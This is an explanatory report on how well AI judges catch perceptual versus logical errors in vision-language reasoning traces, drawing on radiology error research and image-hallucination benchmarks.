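# How reliably AI judges catch errors of perception in reasoning about images

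## What a judge must check when reasoning rests on an image

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. People give these models photographs, charts, scanned documents and medical scans, and ask questions about them. Many of the models write out intermediate steps before answering, and these steps form a reasoning trace. A trace about a chart usually starts with values read from the chart (one bar is at about 40, another at about 55), followed by comparisons, sums and a conclusion.

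Models produce far more reasoning traces than people can read, so developers use other models for much of the grading. A judge is a model that scores, ranks or accepts another model's answer or reasoning trace. Some judges give the whole answer one score, while process reward models score each step of the trace, often to supply a training signal. According to *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), such judges now filter training data, select outputs and supply the reward used to train new models.

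The simplest use of a judge is to filter data. *Be Faithful When Response* (2026) has a judge score each trace from 0 to 2 on four qualities, including how far the trace depends on actual visual evidence, and removes any trace without full marks from the training set. *Learning What Matters* (2026) used a panel of three judges to filter about 414,200 samples, each pairing a preferred answer with a rejected one, and kept about 321,300.

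Judges often select outputs by best-of-N, in which a model writes N candidate answers to one question and the judge keeps the one it scores highest. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, trained a process reward model for this. With eight candidates per question, it raised the accuracy of a model roughly ten times its size by 5.9 points across seven benchmarks. When the judge supplies the reward for training, its mistakes affect more than the answers it scores, because the model in training drifts towards whatever the judge scores highly. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, train a vision-language model this way, with separate scores for faithfulness to the image and for whether the conclusions follow.

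### Two wrong traces about one chart

Suppose two models answer a question about which bar is tallest in a chart with three bars, A at 40, B at 55 and C at 50.

| | A | B | C | Tallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chart | 40 | 55 | 50 | B |
| Trace 1 | 40 | 45 | 50 | C |
| Trace 2 | 40 | 55 | 50 | C |

Both traces end in the same wrong answer. A reader who has only the text can reject trace 2, because 55 is more than 50 and the conclusion contradicts the readings above it. The same reader has no grounds to reject trace 1, because C is the tallest if the bars stand at 40, 45 and 50.

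Better reasoning would not help a judge without the image catch the error in Trace 1. If a second chart showed B at 45, Trace 1 would be an entirely correct answer about that chart, word for word. A judge that sees only the text cannot tell the two cases apart, so it will be wrong about one chart if it accepts the trace and wrong about the other if it rejects it. Trace 2, by contrast, would be wrong about any chart.

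Real models make errors of both perception and reasoning. Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, examined 309 wrong answers that four models gave on a chart-reading test. In one, a model reported 40 where the mark lined up with 50 on the axis. In another, a model correctly read A as 79 and B as 60 but then concluded that A was smaller. *DataVista* (2026), which tests models on videos built around charts, attributes 47.5% of 120 wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro to perception and 42.5% to reasoning.

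A judge can work without the image if it is given information from a person or model that has seen it. In *Chartography*, a benchmark of 100 chart questions from professional practice, Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026) deliberately give their judge an expert's answer instead of the chart. Such a judge would mark both traces wrong because neither ends in B, but it could not tell which step had failed. The judge that Tian and colleagues use for their reward also works without the image, using the response and a list of short written criteria. A criterion such as "reads B as about 55" would be enough to catch the error in trace 1. But another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote those criteria from the image, so if it misread a bar, the judge would check responses against the wrong value.

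A judge normally has no expert answer or list of criteria for a question that a user has just asked, so it has to examine the image itself. Current models read difficult charts poorly. In July 2026, the best of the 30 frontier configurations that Garre and colleagues tested got 45.0% of its attempts right, and the failures were concentrated in visual perception.

### Perceptual errors and logical errors

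A perceptual claim is a statement about what the image shows, such as a colour, a count, a position, a value read off an axis or a finding on a scan. A perceptual error is a false perceptual claim, or the omission of something visible that matters to the answer. A logical error is a step that does not follow from the earlier steps, whether or not those are true.

These definitions overlap at the conclusion. "C is tallest" is false about the chart in both traces, so on a strict reading both end in a false perceptual claim. To avoid counting one mistake twice, a judge can classify each statement by where it comes from. If the model read it from the image, it is a perceptual claim, and the judge checks it against the image. If the model derived it from earlier statements, it is an inference, and the judge checks only whether it follows from them. Each trace then contains exactly one error, the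 reading of B in trace 1 and the comparison in trace 2. A quick check that usually gives the same result is to ask whether some other image could make the trace correct, which is possible for trace 1 but not for trace 2.

Khanbayov and Kurban also separate visual errors from logical ones in their test material. To make a visual error, they change the value of an attribute mentioned in the reasoning trace to a plausible false one and keep the rest of the text consistent with the change. To make a logical error, they insert a step that does not follow and leave every visual claim true.

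*Seeing with You* (2026) uses a different rule for sorting errors. Its instructions attribute a failure to perception whenever a misreading caused the later mistakes, even if the reasoning also fails. This rule helps identify what to fix in a model, but it is poorly suited to studying judges. If a trace contains both a misread chart bar and a faulty inference, a judge can reject it for the inference alone, without looking at the image, and still get credit for catching a perceptual error. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of error by making two altered copies of each correct answer, one with only the visual facts changed and one with the reasoning damaged as well.

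*ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides errors more finely, into seven categories that include visual interpretation errors, reasoning errors and two kinds of calculation error. Under the definitions here, an arithmetic mistake is a logical error, because the result does not follow from the numbers. A false statement about the world, such as a wrong formula, is neither perceptual nor logical, and a judge must know the relevant facts to catch it.

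### Hard cases

If a trace about the example chart states that three bars exceed 45 when only two do, the error is perceptual. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) lists wrong counts as one of five types of perceptual error, along with misidentified objects, wrong attributes, wrong spatial relations and misread text. The same statement is a logical error if the model has first written down the values 40, 55 and 50, because those values already contradict the count.

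A misread axis scale is also a perceptual error, and *DataVista* classifies it as one. If the gridlines mark steps of 20 and the model takes them for steps of 10, it will read the bars as 20, 27.5 and 25. Every reading is false, but the order of the bars is unchanged, so the model will still name B as the tallest and will badly misjudge by how much. Nobody reads a continuous scale exactly, so a judge needs a tolerance before calling a reading false, and the right tolerance varies from chart to chart. Garre and colleagues have experts set it for each question. For an answer of 150 mph on a wind-speed map, the accepted range may be 140 to 150, while a child's growth chart with fine gridlines can be read to half a centimetre. On the example chart, any reasonable tolerance would accept a reading of 54 for B and reject 45.

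"This mass looks malignant" is harder to check because it combines several claims. The claims that there is a mass and that its edge is irregular are perceptual. "Looks malignant" is also perceptual if it means that the mass resembles ones that turn out to be cancer, although checking it takes a trained eye. Whether the mass *is* malignant depends on the tissue, so a biopsy can refute the diagnosis even if nobody misread the scan. A judge that grades the whole statement against the biopsy result will mark some accurate readings wrong and some lucky ones right. It does better to check the description against the image and the step to a diagnosis against medical knowledge.

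Omissions are easy to overlook because every sentence in the trace can be true. Asked which of A, B and C is tallest, a model writes that A stands at 40 and C at 50, never mentions B, which stands at 55, and answers C. Leaving out B is a perceptual error here, but it would have been fine if the question had been only whether C is taller than A. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) includes the removal of an important detail among the errors it plants to test judges, and groups it with wrong colours and invented objects. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) checks whether a written description is sufficient on its own to deduce the correct answer, which the description of A and C is not. Duan and colleagues classify some such cases as incomplete reasoning. This report treats the error as perceptual if the model never reported the needed detail, and as logical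 if it wrote down 55 for B and then ignored it.

Perceptual errors include failing to report something that is in the image, which radiologists call a miss, and reporting something that is not there, which AI researchers call a hallucination.

A false reading can also lead to the right answer. If a model reads B as 70, it will correctly conclude that B is tallest. The reading is still a perceptual error, and it would produce a wrong answer if the question asked for the difference between B and C. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on this problem with pairs of traces that both reach the correct answer, one of which contains a single planted fault.

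Some training methods teach judges to accept these errors. To label the steps in their training data, Wang, Gao and colleagues had a model continue each partial solution 16 times and counted the latest step as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer. Reading B as 70 is a correct step under that rule. They found that a stricter threshold produced a worse judge. In their benchmark for testing judges, however, people labelled every step.

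In the last case, the text reveals an error that a judge should need the image to catch. Khanbayov and Kurban used maps of the United States with one state highlighted and asked for its capital. In the first version, the reasoning trace named the state, so judges that never saw the map caught nearly every planted false capital from their knowledge of geography. Removing the name from the trace didn't help, because the question also named the state. After it was removed there too, judges could still catch the error because the false capital was almost never among the four answer options. Once this was also fixed, the detection rates of judges without the image fell to between 36% and 64%, about what guessing would give. If the surrounding text contains any clue to a planted perceptual error, catching the error therefore doesn't show that a judge looked at the image.

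### Forms of judging and basic measures

In single-answer scoring, the judge receives the question, the image and one answer, and returns a score, often from 1 to 5. If trace 1 gets a 4 and a trace that reads all three bars correctly also gets a 4, the judge has failed to penalise the misreading. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one. If it picks a correct trace over one with a misreading, like trace 1, in 70 of 100 pairs, its accuracy is 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

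When a judge compares two traces, their disagreement about bar B, 45 in one and 55 in the other, shows which bar to check. A single trace gives no such clue. Khan and colleagues found pairwise comparison more reliable than judging a single trace. But a forced choice between trace 1 and trace 2 produces a winner even though both are wrong, and in everyday use there is often only one answer to judge. Khan and colleagues also describe reference-guided scoring, in which the judge is given a reference answer, for the minority of tasks that have one.

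When a judge accepts or flags traces one at a time, its sensitivity is the share of flawed traces it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean traces it wrongly flags. If a judge flags 60 of 100 traces that contain a misread bar and 10 of 100 clean traces, its sensitivity is 60% and its false-positive rate is 10%. Both numbers are needed, because a judge that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. *OSReward* (2026), a test of 27 judges that grade AI agents using computers, therefore reports the share of failed runs caught and the share of successful runs accepted, and averages the two. That average is 75% for the judge in the example and 50% for one that flags everything.

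How common errors are matters as well. Give the same judge 1,000 traces of which only 50 contain a misreading. It catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 clean traces, so about three flags in four are false alarms. (Some papers use the vocabulary the other way round. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, call it a false positive when a judge *rewards* a step that rests on something not in the image. Here a positive is always a flag.)

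Khanbayov and Kurban have the judge score a clean reasoning trace and a copy with one planted visual error, both with the original image. The visual-error detection rate is the share of cases in which the clean trace gets the strictly higher score, so ties count as failures. The logical-error detection rate is calculated the same way, with a planted logical error. If the text holds no clue to the visual error, a judge that ignores the image scores the flawed copy higher as often as the clean one, so its expected detection rate is at most 50%. With ties in 20% of cases, the expected rate is half of the remaining 80%, or 40%.

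### Radiology as a comparison

Radiologists were checking each other's readings of images long before AI judges existed, and in many breast-screening programmes a second radiologist routinely reads every mammogram. These readers train for years, and a biopsy, an operation or a cancer that appears after a clear scan often shows later whether they were right. Researchers can therefore count what trained readers miss and what a second reader catches, over far more cases than any study of AI judges has covered. The comparison with AI judges is weak in several ways, though. A second radiologist starts from the image and can work without knowing what the first concluded, while a judge usually receives another model's account before it examines the image. Screening readers look for one disease in standardised images, but a judge may have to check images as different as bar charts and street scenes.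 A judge may also share training data with the model it grades, or even be the same model, so the two may be less independent than two radiologists. Finally, the true answer is harder to establish in screening than for a chart, where a bar's height can be checked against the underlying data. A woman whom both readers clear does not normally get a biopsy, so a cancer they both missed may be found years later or never.

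## How radiologists miss what an image shows

When a radiologist misses a tumour, the written report looks the same whether the radiologist never looked at that part of the image or studied it and judged it harmless. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody told these two cases apart by recording the radiologists' eye movements.

### Search, recognition and decision errors

People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so they examine an image in a series of short pauses, called fixations, with quick jumps in between. An eye tracker records where each fixation falls and how long it lasts. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians who were searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that can be early cancers, and then sorted the nodules that the clinicians had missed. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the rules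 for sorting them:

- In a search error, no fixation comes within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, which is about 3 cm on a screen 60 cm away.
- In a recognition error, the reader looks at the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds. The gaze passes over it, and the reader does not pick it out from the background.
- In a decision error, the reader looks for longer than 600 milliseconds and still does not report the nodule. The long look suggests that the reader noticed something there and wrongly dismissed it.

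About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors, so the reader had looked at the nodule in roughly 70% of the misses. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019), a review of this research, reports similar proportions in several other studies.

The cut-offs are rough. A reader can sometimes detect a nodule without looking straight at it. When Carmody, Nodine and Kundel showed chest X-rays for only 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation, the detection rate fell by half for nodules 5 degrees from the point of gaze. A reader may therefore have partly seen a nodule that the 2.8-degree rule counts as never looked at. The time limit is rough too. In *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels* (2026), an eye-tracking study of chest X-rays, a long enough look did not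 ensure detection. Microsaccades, the tiny eye movements that people make during a fixation, also mattered, especially for faint findings. In some supposed decision errors, then, the reader may never have made out the nodule.

A long look at one spot gives some information about whether a radiologist missed something there. According to Wu and Wolfe, radiologists did better after Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski showed them the spots where they had looked for a long time without reporting anything. Other experiments with gaze feedback, reported in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, found no benefit. Radiologists could hardly identify these spots from memory. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then marked 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else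 would have looked.

The 30/25/45 split also comes from a single task, searching for nodules on flat X-rays. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* compares it with results from three-dimensional scans. In lung CT, where the reader scrolls through a stack of cross-sections, decision errors were a fairly small share of misses. In virtual fly-throughs of the colon, most misses were recognition errors, and search errors were rare.

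In a lung CT study reported by Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists differed both in how many small nodules their gaze covered and in how many of those they recognized. On average, they looked at only 26.7% of the lung, and the area each reader searched contained between 86 and 143 of the 157 nodules. Readers often missed nodules within that area. One recognized 47 of 100, while another recognized 103 of 124. They rarely detected a nodule without looking near it, as 990 of the 992 correct detections were close to a point where the reader had looked.

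Radiologists can correctly judge an image abnormal without finding the lesion. Evans and colleagues, in work that Wu and Wolfe review, showed radiologists mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. They told normal from abnormal cases better than chance but did no better than chance at marking the suspicious spot. A correct verdict of "abnormal" is therefore weak evidence that a radiologist has found the lesion.

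### Classes drawn from hospital records

Hospitals rarely have eye-tracking data, so reviewers usually work from the images and the reports. Renfrew and colleagues (1992) classified the errors in 182 cases that doctors presented at problem case conferences between August 1986 and October 1990. They counted 126 perceptual errors, of which 64 were false negatives, 15 were false positives and 47 were misclassifications. The other 56 cases were mishaps: 38 complications and 18 communication failures. They used "perceptual" broadly, since a radiologist can misclassify a finding after seeing it clearly.

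Kim and Mansfield (2014), in *Fool me twice*, expanded this scheme to twelve classes. According to *Errors in Radiology*, two radiologists reviewed 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses, collected between July 2002 and January 2010, and found 1,269 errors. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, reports percentages from this study as shares of all errors, while Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues (2024), in *Let us talk about mistakes*, report figures about twice as high that add up to more than 100%. The two sets agree if the higher figures are shares of examinations, because each examination contained 1.9 errors on average.

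| Class | What happened | Share of errors (Brady) | Share of examinations (Sorantin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | The reader did not report a visible abnormality | 42% | 82% |
| Satisfaction of search | The reader found one abnormality and overlooked another | 22% | 44% |
| Faulty reasoning | The reader saw the abnormality and gave it the wrong cause | 9% | 17% |
| Location | The abnormality lay outside the area of interest | 7% | 14% |
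| Satisfaction of report | The reader relied on an earlier report | 6% | 12% |

Misses greatly outnumber errors of reasoning in this sample, partly because every examination in it had a delayed diagnosis. For the same reason, the sample provides little evidence about false alarms and none about how often radiologists err overall, which Brady puts at 3–5% of examinations in everyday practice. AuntMinnie's *One third of delayed diagnoses not recognized on subsequent exams* reports that in 196 of the 656 cases, radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later examination.

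Brady also divides radiological errors more broadly, into 60–80% perceptual and 20–40% cognitive. Kundel's decision errors alone made up 45% of misses, which seems too high to fit within Brady's cognitive share. The difference probably comes from the method. If a radiologist looks at a nodule for a full second, dismisses it and writes nothing, the eye tracker records a decision error, but a reviewer with only the report sees only that the nodule wasn't mentioned.

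### Satisfaction of search

*Why we still miss breast cancers* (2026) describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. The mammogram showed an obvious mass there, and a biopsy found cancer. A later CT scan showed a second mass in the left breast, which was also cancer. When radiologists reviewed the mammogram, they found a subtle asymmetry on the left that had been missed in the first reading.

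One case cannot show that the first tumour caused the miss, because the radiologist might have overlooked the asymmetry anyway. An experiment has to compare the same faint target with and without an obvious one beside it. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this by hiding semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Each participant saw only one of three versions of each scene, which contained a faint face, an obvious face or both. The 18 radiologists found 68.5% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 50.0% of those that appeared with an obvious one. Among 60 people without medical training, the rates were 58.3% and 48.1%.

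The comparison also shows how a review of past cases can exaggerate satisfaction of search. The radiologists missed 50% of the faint faces next to an obvious one, but they missed 31.5% even when the faint face was alone. More than half of the misses next to an obvious face would therefore have happened without it. A reviewer who found such misses in hospital records could easily attribute them all to satisfaction of search. Many of the misses in Kim and Mansfield's 22% might have happened anyway, but forest scenes are too unlike X-rays to estimate how many.

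The name "satisfaction of search" comes from an old explanation, that a reader who has found something is satisfied and stops looking. Early tests contradicted this explanation. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) recount in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* that Berbaum and colleagues found radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. Wu and Wolfe describe a later eye-tracking study of chest X-rays by Berbaum's group, in which 35% of these errors were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors, so the readers had usually looked at the abnormality they failed to report.

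Hollingworth and colleagues did find early stopping. Radiologists who found the obvious face but missed the faint one ended the trial after 21.4 seconds on average, even including the time they took to report the obvious face. When the scene held only a faint face and they missed it, they ended the trial after 31.9 seconds. In the larger untrained group, people who searched longer after a first find detected more of the faint faces. The radiologist sample was less than half the size the researchers had calculated they needed, and all participants worked against a time limit, which may encourage people to stop early.

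Adamo and colleagues discuss two other explanations. A first find may lead people to look for more of the same. In simulated baggage screening, people missed fewer second items when the two items were alike. A first find may also occupy working memory. In another experiment, people missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared once they had found it. Each explanation has some support, but none explains all the results. Telling readers to keep searching would help with early stopping, but it might do little for a reader who has already looked at the second abnormality and passed over it.

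### Rare and unexpected findings

Readers also miss a larger share of abnormalities when abnormalities are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which Wolfe and colleagues varied only how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

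Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

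| | Hospital routine, about 1% with cancer | Study session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false positives could be due to chance, but the difference in misses is too large to be. The radiologists had missed 15 cancers during routine work. In the study session, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

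When abnormalities are rare, readers may demand stronger evidence before they call something abnormal, or they may stop searching sooner. Evans and colleagues think the first is the main effect, which fits the lower rate of false positives in routine work. They could not vary rarity alone, because a radiologist would notice at once if half the women in a real clinic had cancer, so their comparison also reflects the difference between a clinic and a test. They argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the radiologists believed that the patients were real.

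In the mammography study, sensitivity was 88% in the test session and 70% in the clinic, on the same images. A test set in which half the cases are abnormal may therefore overstate how well a human reader will do at work. This drop in sensitivity is different from the effect of rare errors on false alarms, where most flags are wrong even if sensitivity stays the same.

Radiologists can also overlook something large because they are searching for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in lung CT scans. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla across five slices of the last scan. People saw it easily in a visibility test, but 20 of the 24 radiologists did not notice it. Wu and Wolfe report that the radiologists spent an average of nearly six seconds on those slices and 329 milliseconds looking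 at the gorilla itself. Under Kundel's scheme, most of these misses look like recognition errors. The radiologists were looking for small, round, white spots, which the gorilla did not resemble.

Radiologists objected that gorillas do not occur in lungs, whereas a doctor checking for pneumonia knows that a patient may also have cancer. Wu and Wolfe accept this objection and describe a fairer experiment, in which volunteers searched for three specific pictures and for any member of three broad categories, such as animals, hats or fruit. The volunteers easily found the specific pictures but missed more than 30% of the items from the categories, even though they knew to look for them.

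### Visible in retrospect

To count a miss, someone has to decide that the finding was visible on the image, and that person usually already knows that the patient had a tumour. The result is hindsight bias, which Brady describes as the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe, wrongly, that they would have predicted it. In one lung cancer screening study he cites, 90% of the cancers were visible in retrospect on earlier X-rays, in one case 53 months earlier.

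Another study in Brady's review measured how much knowing the outcome affects what radiologists find. Harvey and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of women later found to have breast cancer. Reviewers who did not know about the later findings identified signs of cancer in 41% of cases, compared with 75% for reviewers who did. The reviewers without this knowledge therefore missed close to half of the cancers that were "visible in retrospect". Even 41% may overstate what radiologists would find in routine work, if the blind reviewers expected more cancers than are usual in a clinic.

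Interval cancers raise the same difficulty. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that 20–25% of interval cancers are visible on earlier mammograms. These figures come from informed reviews, so the share that a careful reader could have caught at the time may be lower. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* (2026), which also reviews the human literature, distinguishes a discrepancy, where two readings disagree, from an error, where a reading is wrong by an appropriate reference standard.

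The mammography experiment on rare cancers offers a way to avoid the problem of hindsight. Some of its 50 cancer cases were old mammograms that radiologists had originally reported as clear. The radiologist who selected them knew about the later diagnosis, so hindsight alone could have made those cancers look visible. But readers who had not been told where to look found all 15 of the cancers missed in routine work. Detection by such readers is much better evidence that a finding was detectable than a review by someone who knows where it is.

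### Counterparts in a model without gaze

A vision-language model has no eye movements to track. Software typically divides the image into small patches and passes them all to the model together, so the model receives every part of the image, whereas a radiologist can fail to look at part of an X-ray. Each kind of human miss still has a possible counterpart in models, but evidence from models supports few of these parallels.

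| In radiologists | Possible counterpart in a model | Basis for the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Search error | Software shrinks or crops the image, and a small detail disappears | Analogy |
| Recognition error | The detail reaches the model, which fails to pick it out | Analogy |
| Decision error | The model registers the detail, but its answer ignores it | Analogy, until someone tests the model's internal states |
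| Under-reading | The answer omits or misreads something visible | Evidence from models' answers |
| Faulty reasoning | The answer describes the image correctly and draws the wrong conclusion | Evidence from models' answers |
| Satisfaction of search | A judge finds one error and overlooks a second | Analogy |
| Low prevalence | A judge catches a smaller share of errors when errors are rare | Weak analogy |
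| Inattentional blindness | A judge misses an error that its instructions do not mention | Analogy |
| Satisfaction of report | A judge accepts the trace's description instead of checking the image | Analogy, open to direct test |

The two mappings that have evidence describe what appears in the text, and the chart answers that Duan and colleagues examined include both kinds of error. Kundel's three classes describe what happened before the reader wrote anything, so an answer that leaves out bar B could fit any of them.

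In the eye-tracking results, radiologists looked straight at most of the nodules they missed. This is a reason for caution about replacing gaze with attention weights, the numbers inside a model that set how much each image patch contributes at a given step. Even if the weights do resemble gaze, a high weight on the right patch would not show that the model had recognised what was there. A model's statement that it has examined a region carefully also helps little, since the model can write this whether or not the region affected its answer.

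Researchers can easily test a judge for satisfaction of search by copying the design of the forest experiment. They would make three versions of each reasoning trace, one with a subtle misreading, one with a glaring misreading and one with both, and ask the judge to list every error. If the judge reports the subtle misreading less often when the glaring one is also there, it shows the same effect, whatever the cause. A single overall score would not reveal this, because the glaring error lowers the score whether or not the judge notices the subtle one.

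The comparison between radiologists and AI judges is weak for the prevalence effect, because the effect in humans seems to depend on experience. A radiologist who has read hundreds of clear mammograms in a row expects the next one to be clear. A judge that grades each trace in a separate session has no memory of the earlier ones. Its threshold for reporting an error could still depend on how common errors were in its training data, or on an instruction that most traces are sound. To test for a prevalence effect, researchers could have a judge grade the same flawed traces in two sessions, one with mostly clean traces and one with many flawed ones.

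Hindsight bias applies directly to tests of AI judges, because it affects the people who build the tests. Someone who plants a wrong value in a trace knows which bar in the chart to look at and may overestimate how easily others would notice the mistake. A judge's misses are easier to interpret if people who don't know where the errors are have checked the same traces. If they also miss a planted error, the image may be too hard to read, and the judge's miss is little evidence of a weakness specific to AI judges.

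## What vision-language models get wrong when they describe images

Most judges of visual reasoning are themselves vision-language models. To check a claim about an image, the judge has to read the image, as the model it is judging did, so the errors models make when describing images give a rough idea of what a judge may get wrong.

### Kinds of hallucination

Researchers usually sort hallucinations by what the false statement is about. Suppose a photograph shows three red cups to the left of a bowl, with a tin labelled "TEA" behind them.

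| Class | A false statement about the photograph |
|---|---|
| Object | "A spoon lies next to the bowl" (there is no spoon) |
| Attribute | "The cups are blue" |
| Relation | "The cups are to the right of the bowl" |
| Count | "There are four cups" |
| Text reading | "The label on the tin reads SEA" |

*Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) covers the first four classes with questions about several images at once. In one question, a model has to say whether a keyboard appears in pictures of offices and game consoles. None of them contains a keyboard, but a model could say yes by relying on what offices usually contain. In another, it has to count the sandwiches across several pictures, and it could miscount because some are cut into pieces or partly hidden, which makes them hard to make out.

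The spoon in the table is a fabrication, while leaving out the bowl would be an omission. The other four classes usually involve both. For example, a model that calls the red cups blue has fabricated one color and omitted the real one.

Fabrications are easier to find than omissions because a checker can compare each statement with the image. To find an omission, the checker needs a separate list of what the image contains and has to decide which items matter. If a model writes shorter, vaguer descriptions, it will fabricate less and omit more, so a test that counts only fabrications will show an improvement.

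### CHAIR and POPE

For several years, researchers mostly measured object hallucination with two tests, CHAIR and POPE. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR in 2018 to check captions. A model writes a caption for a photograph from COCO, a collection in which people have marked every object from 80 everyday categories. A program picks out the object words in the caption, matches synonyms to the categories ("mug" to "cup") and checks them against the objects marked in the photograph. One CHAIR score is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the photograph, and another is the share of captions that mention at least one such object. If a caption reads "three cups, a bowl and a spoon" and one of those three kinds of object is missing from the photograph, the first score is 33%.

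CHAIR cannot detect a wrong colour, position or count, because it only checks whether an object is present. It would also miss an invented kettle, because COCO has no category for kettles. CHAIR does not penalise omissions either, so the caption "a bowl" would get a perfect score of 0%.

In POPE, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model answers yes/no questions such as "Is there a spoon in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present, so a model that always says yes scores 50%. The researchers chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from objects that often appear alongside something in the photograph. The last kind is the hardest, because a model that has learned that spoons go with bowls will tend to say yes about a photograph of a bowl without a spoon.

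POPE tests for both fabrications (a wrong "yes") and misses (a wrong "no"), but only for the objects in its questions. Because each question names the object, a model that says "yes" when asked about a bowl might still leave it out of a description. POPE also doesn't test attributes, relations, counts or text.

*FREAK*, a newer benchmark, criticises earlier hallucination tests as oversimplified and saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the results to separate them. It uses realistic photographs with small edits that contradict common sense. For example, if a photo showed a dog with five legs, a model that relied on what dogs usually look like would count four, so a correct answer is better evidence that the model used the image.

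For longer descriptions, *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) replaces CHAIR's fixed list of categories with criteria written for each image. It has more than 12,000 criteria for 1,038 images dense with information. The criteria come from detailed reference captions, so a description can lose marks for omitting details as well as for inventing or misreading them. GPT-5.4 scored about 61% and Qwen3.6-Plus about 62%. Models did better on natural photographs than on other kinds of image. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, still includes 250 POPE questions among its perception tests.

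### Perception in 2026

Moonshot AI, the company that makes the Kimi models, published PerceptionBench in July 2026. It has 3,000 questions about images, covering ten skills, each with a short reference answer. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as of September 21, 2026. None of the 16 models on it reached 60%. The table gives the results for five of them in percent.

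| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 59.7 | 58.5 | 57.2 | 56.2 | 52.0 |
| Locating things | 76.7 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| Relations | 69.7 | 68.2 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 53.6 |
| Counting | 62.4 | 59.7 | 52.9 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| Attributes | 62.1 | 59.4 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 54.5 |
| Reading text | 54.9 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 59.6 |
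| Hallucination | 26.9 | 41.7 | 45.0 | 40.6 | 50.6 |

The models' overall scores are close, but their scores on individual skills differ a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest overall score in the table but the lowest on the hallucination questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash has the reverse. A developer who picked a judge by its overall score could therefore choose one that is weak on the errors it has to catch.

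That leaderboard did not include GPT-6 or Gemini 4, but two tests from November 2026 covered models from those families. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests visual perception and includes GPT-6 Astra. The best score by any model in its main results was 92.6% for recognising grids and 78.7% for charts, but only 27.5% for counting. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer 161 questions about scientific images three times each, and can use tools to inspect the images and run code. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 64%, meaning it got 103 questions right all three times. GPT-6 Astra did so on 101. These questions also require scientific reasoning, so some of the failures may not be errors of perception.

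### Correct answers with perceptual errors

Kanade and Ganu (2026), in *Do You See Me*, measured how often a model answers correctly despite misreading the image. They collected 150 IQ-test-style puzzles from two existing benchmarks. These puzzles consist of simple shapes and need little outside knowledge, so a wrong answer probably comes from an error in perception or reasoning. For each puzzle, they added a perception question about a detail in the figure that mattered to the solution, such as the number of triangles. Each model answered the puzzle and the perception question separately, and in several cases models solved the puzzle but got the perception question wrong.

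The researchers then read the reasoning traces of the best model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, and marked every error as one of perception, reasoning or arithmetic. Of the traces that ended in a correct answer, 29.0% contained a perceptual error, and only 54.8% had no error of any kind. An earlier version of the paper by Kanade and Ganu reports that the model solved 41% of the puzzles, or about 62, which fits 18 traces with a perceptual error and 34 with no error. With so few traces, the true rate of perceptual errors behind correct answers to puzzles like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 41%. The rate may also be quite different for current models, since Claude Sonnet 3.5 dates from 2024.

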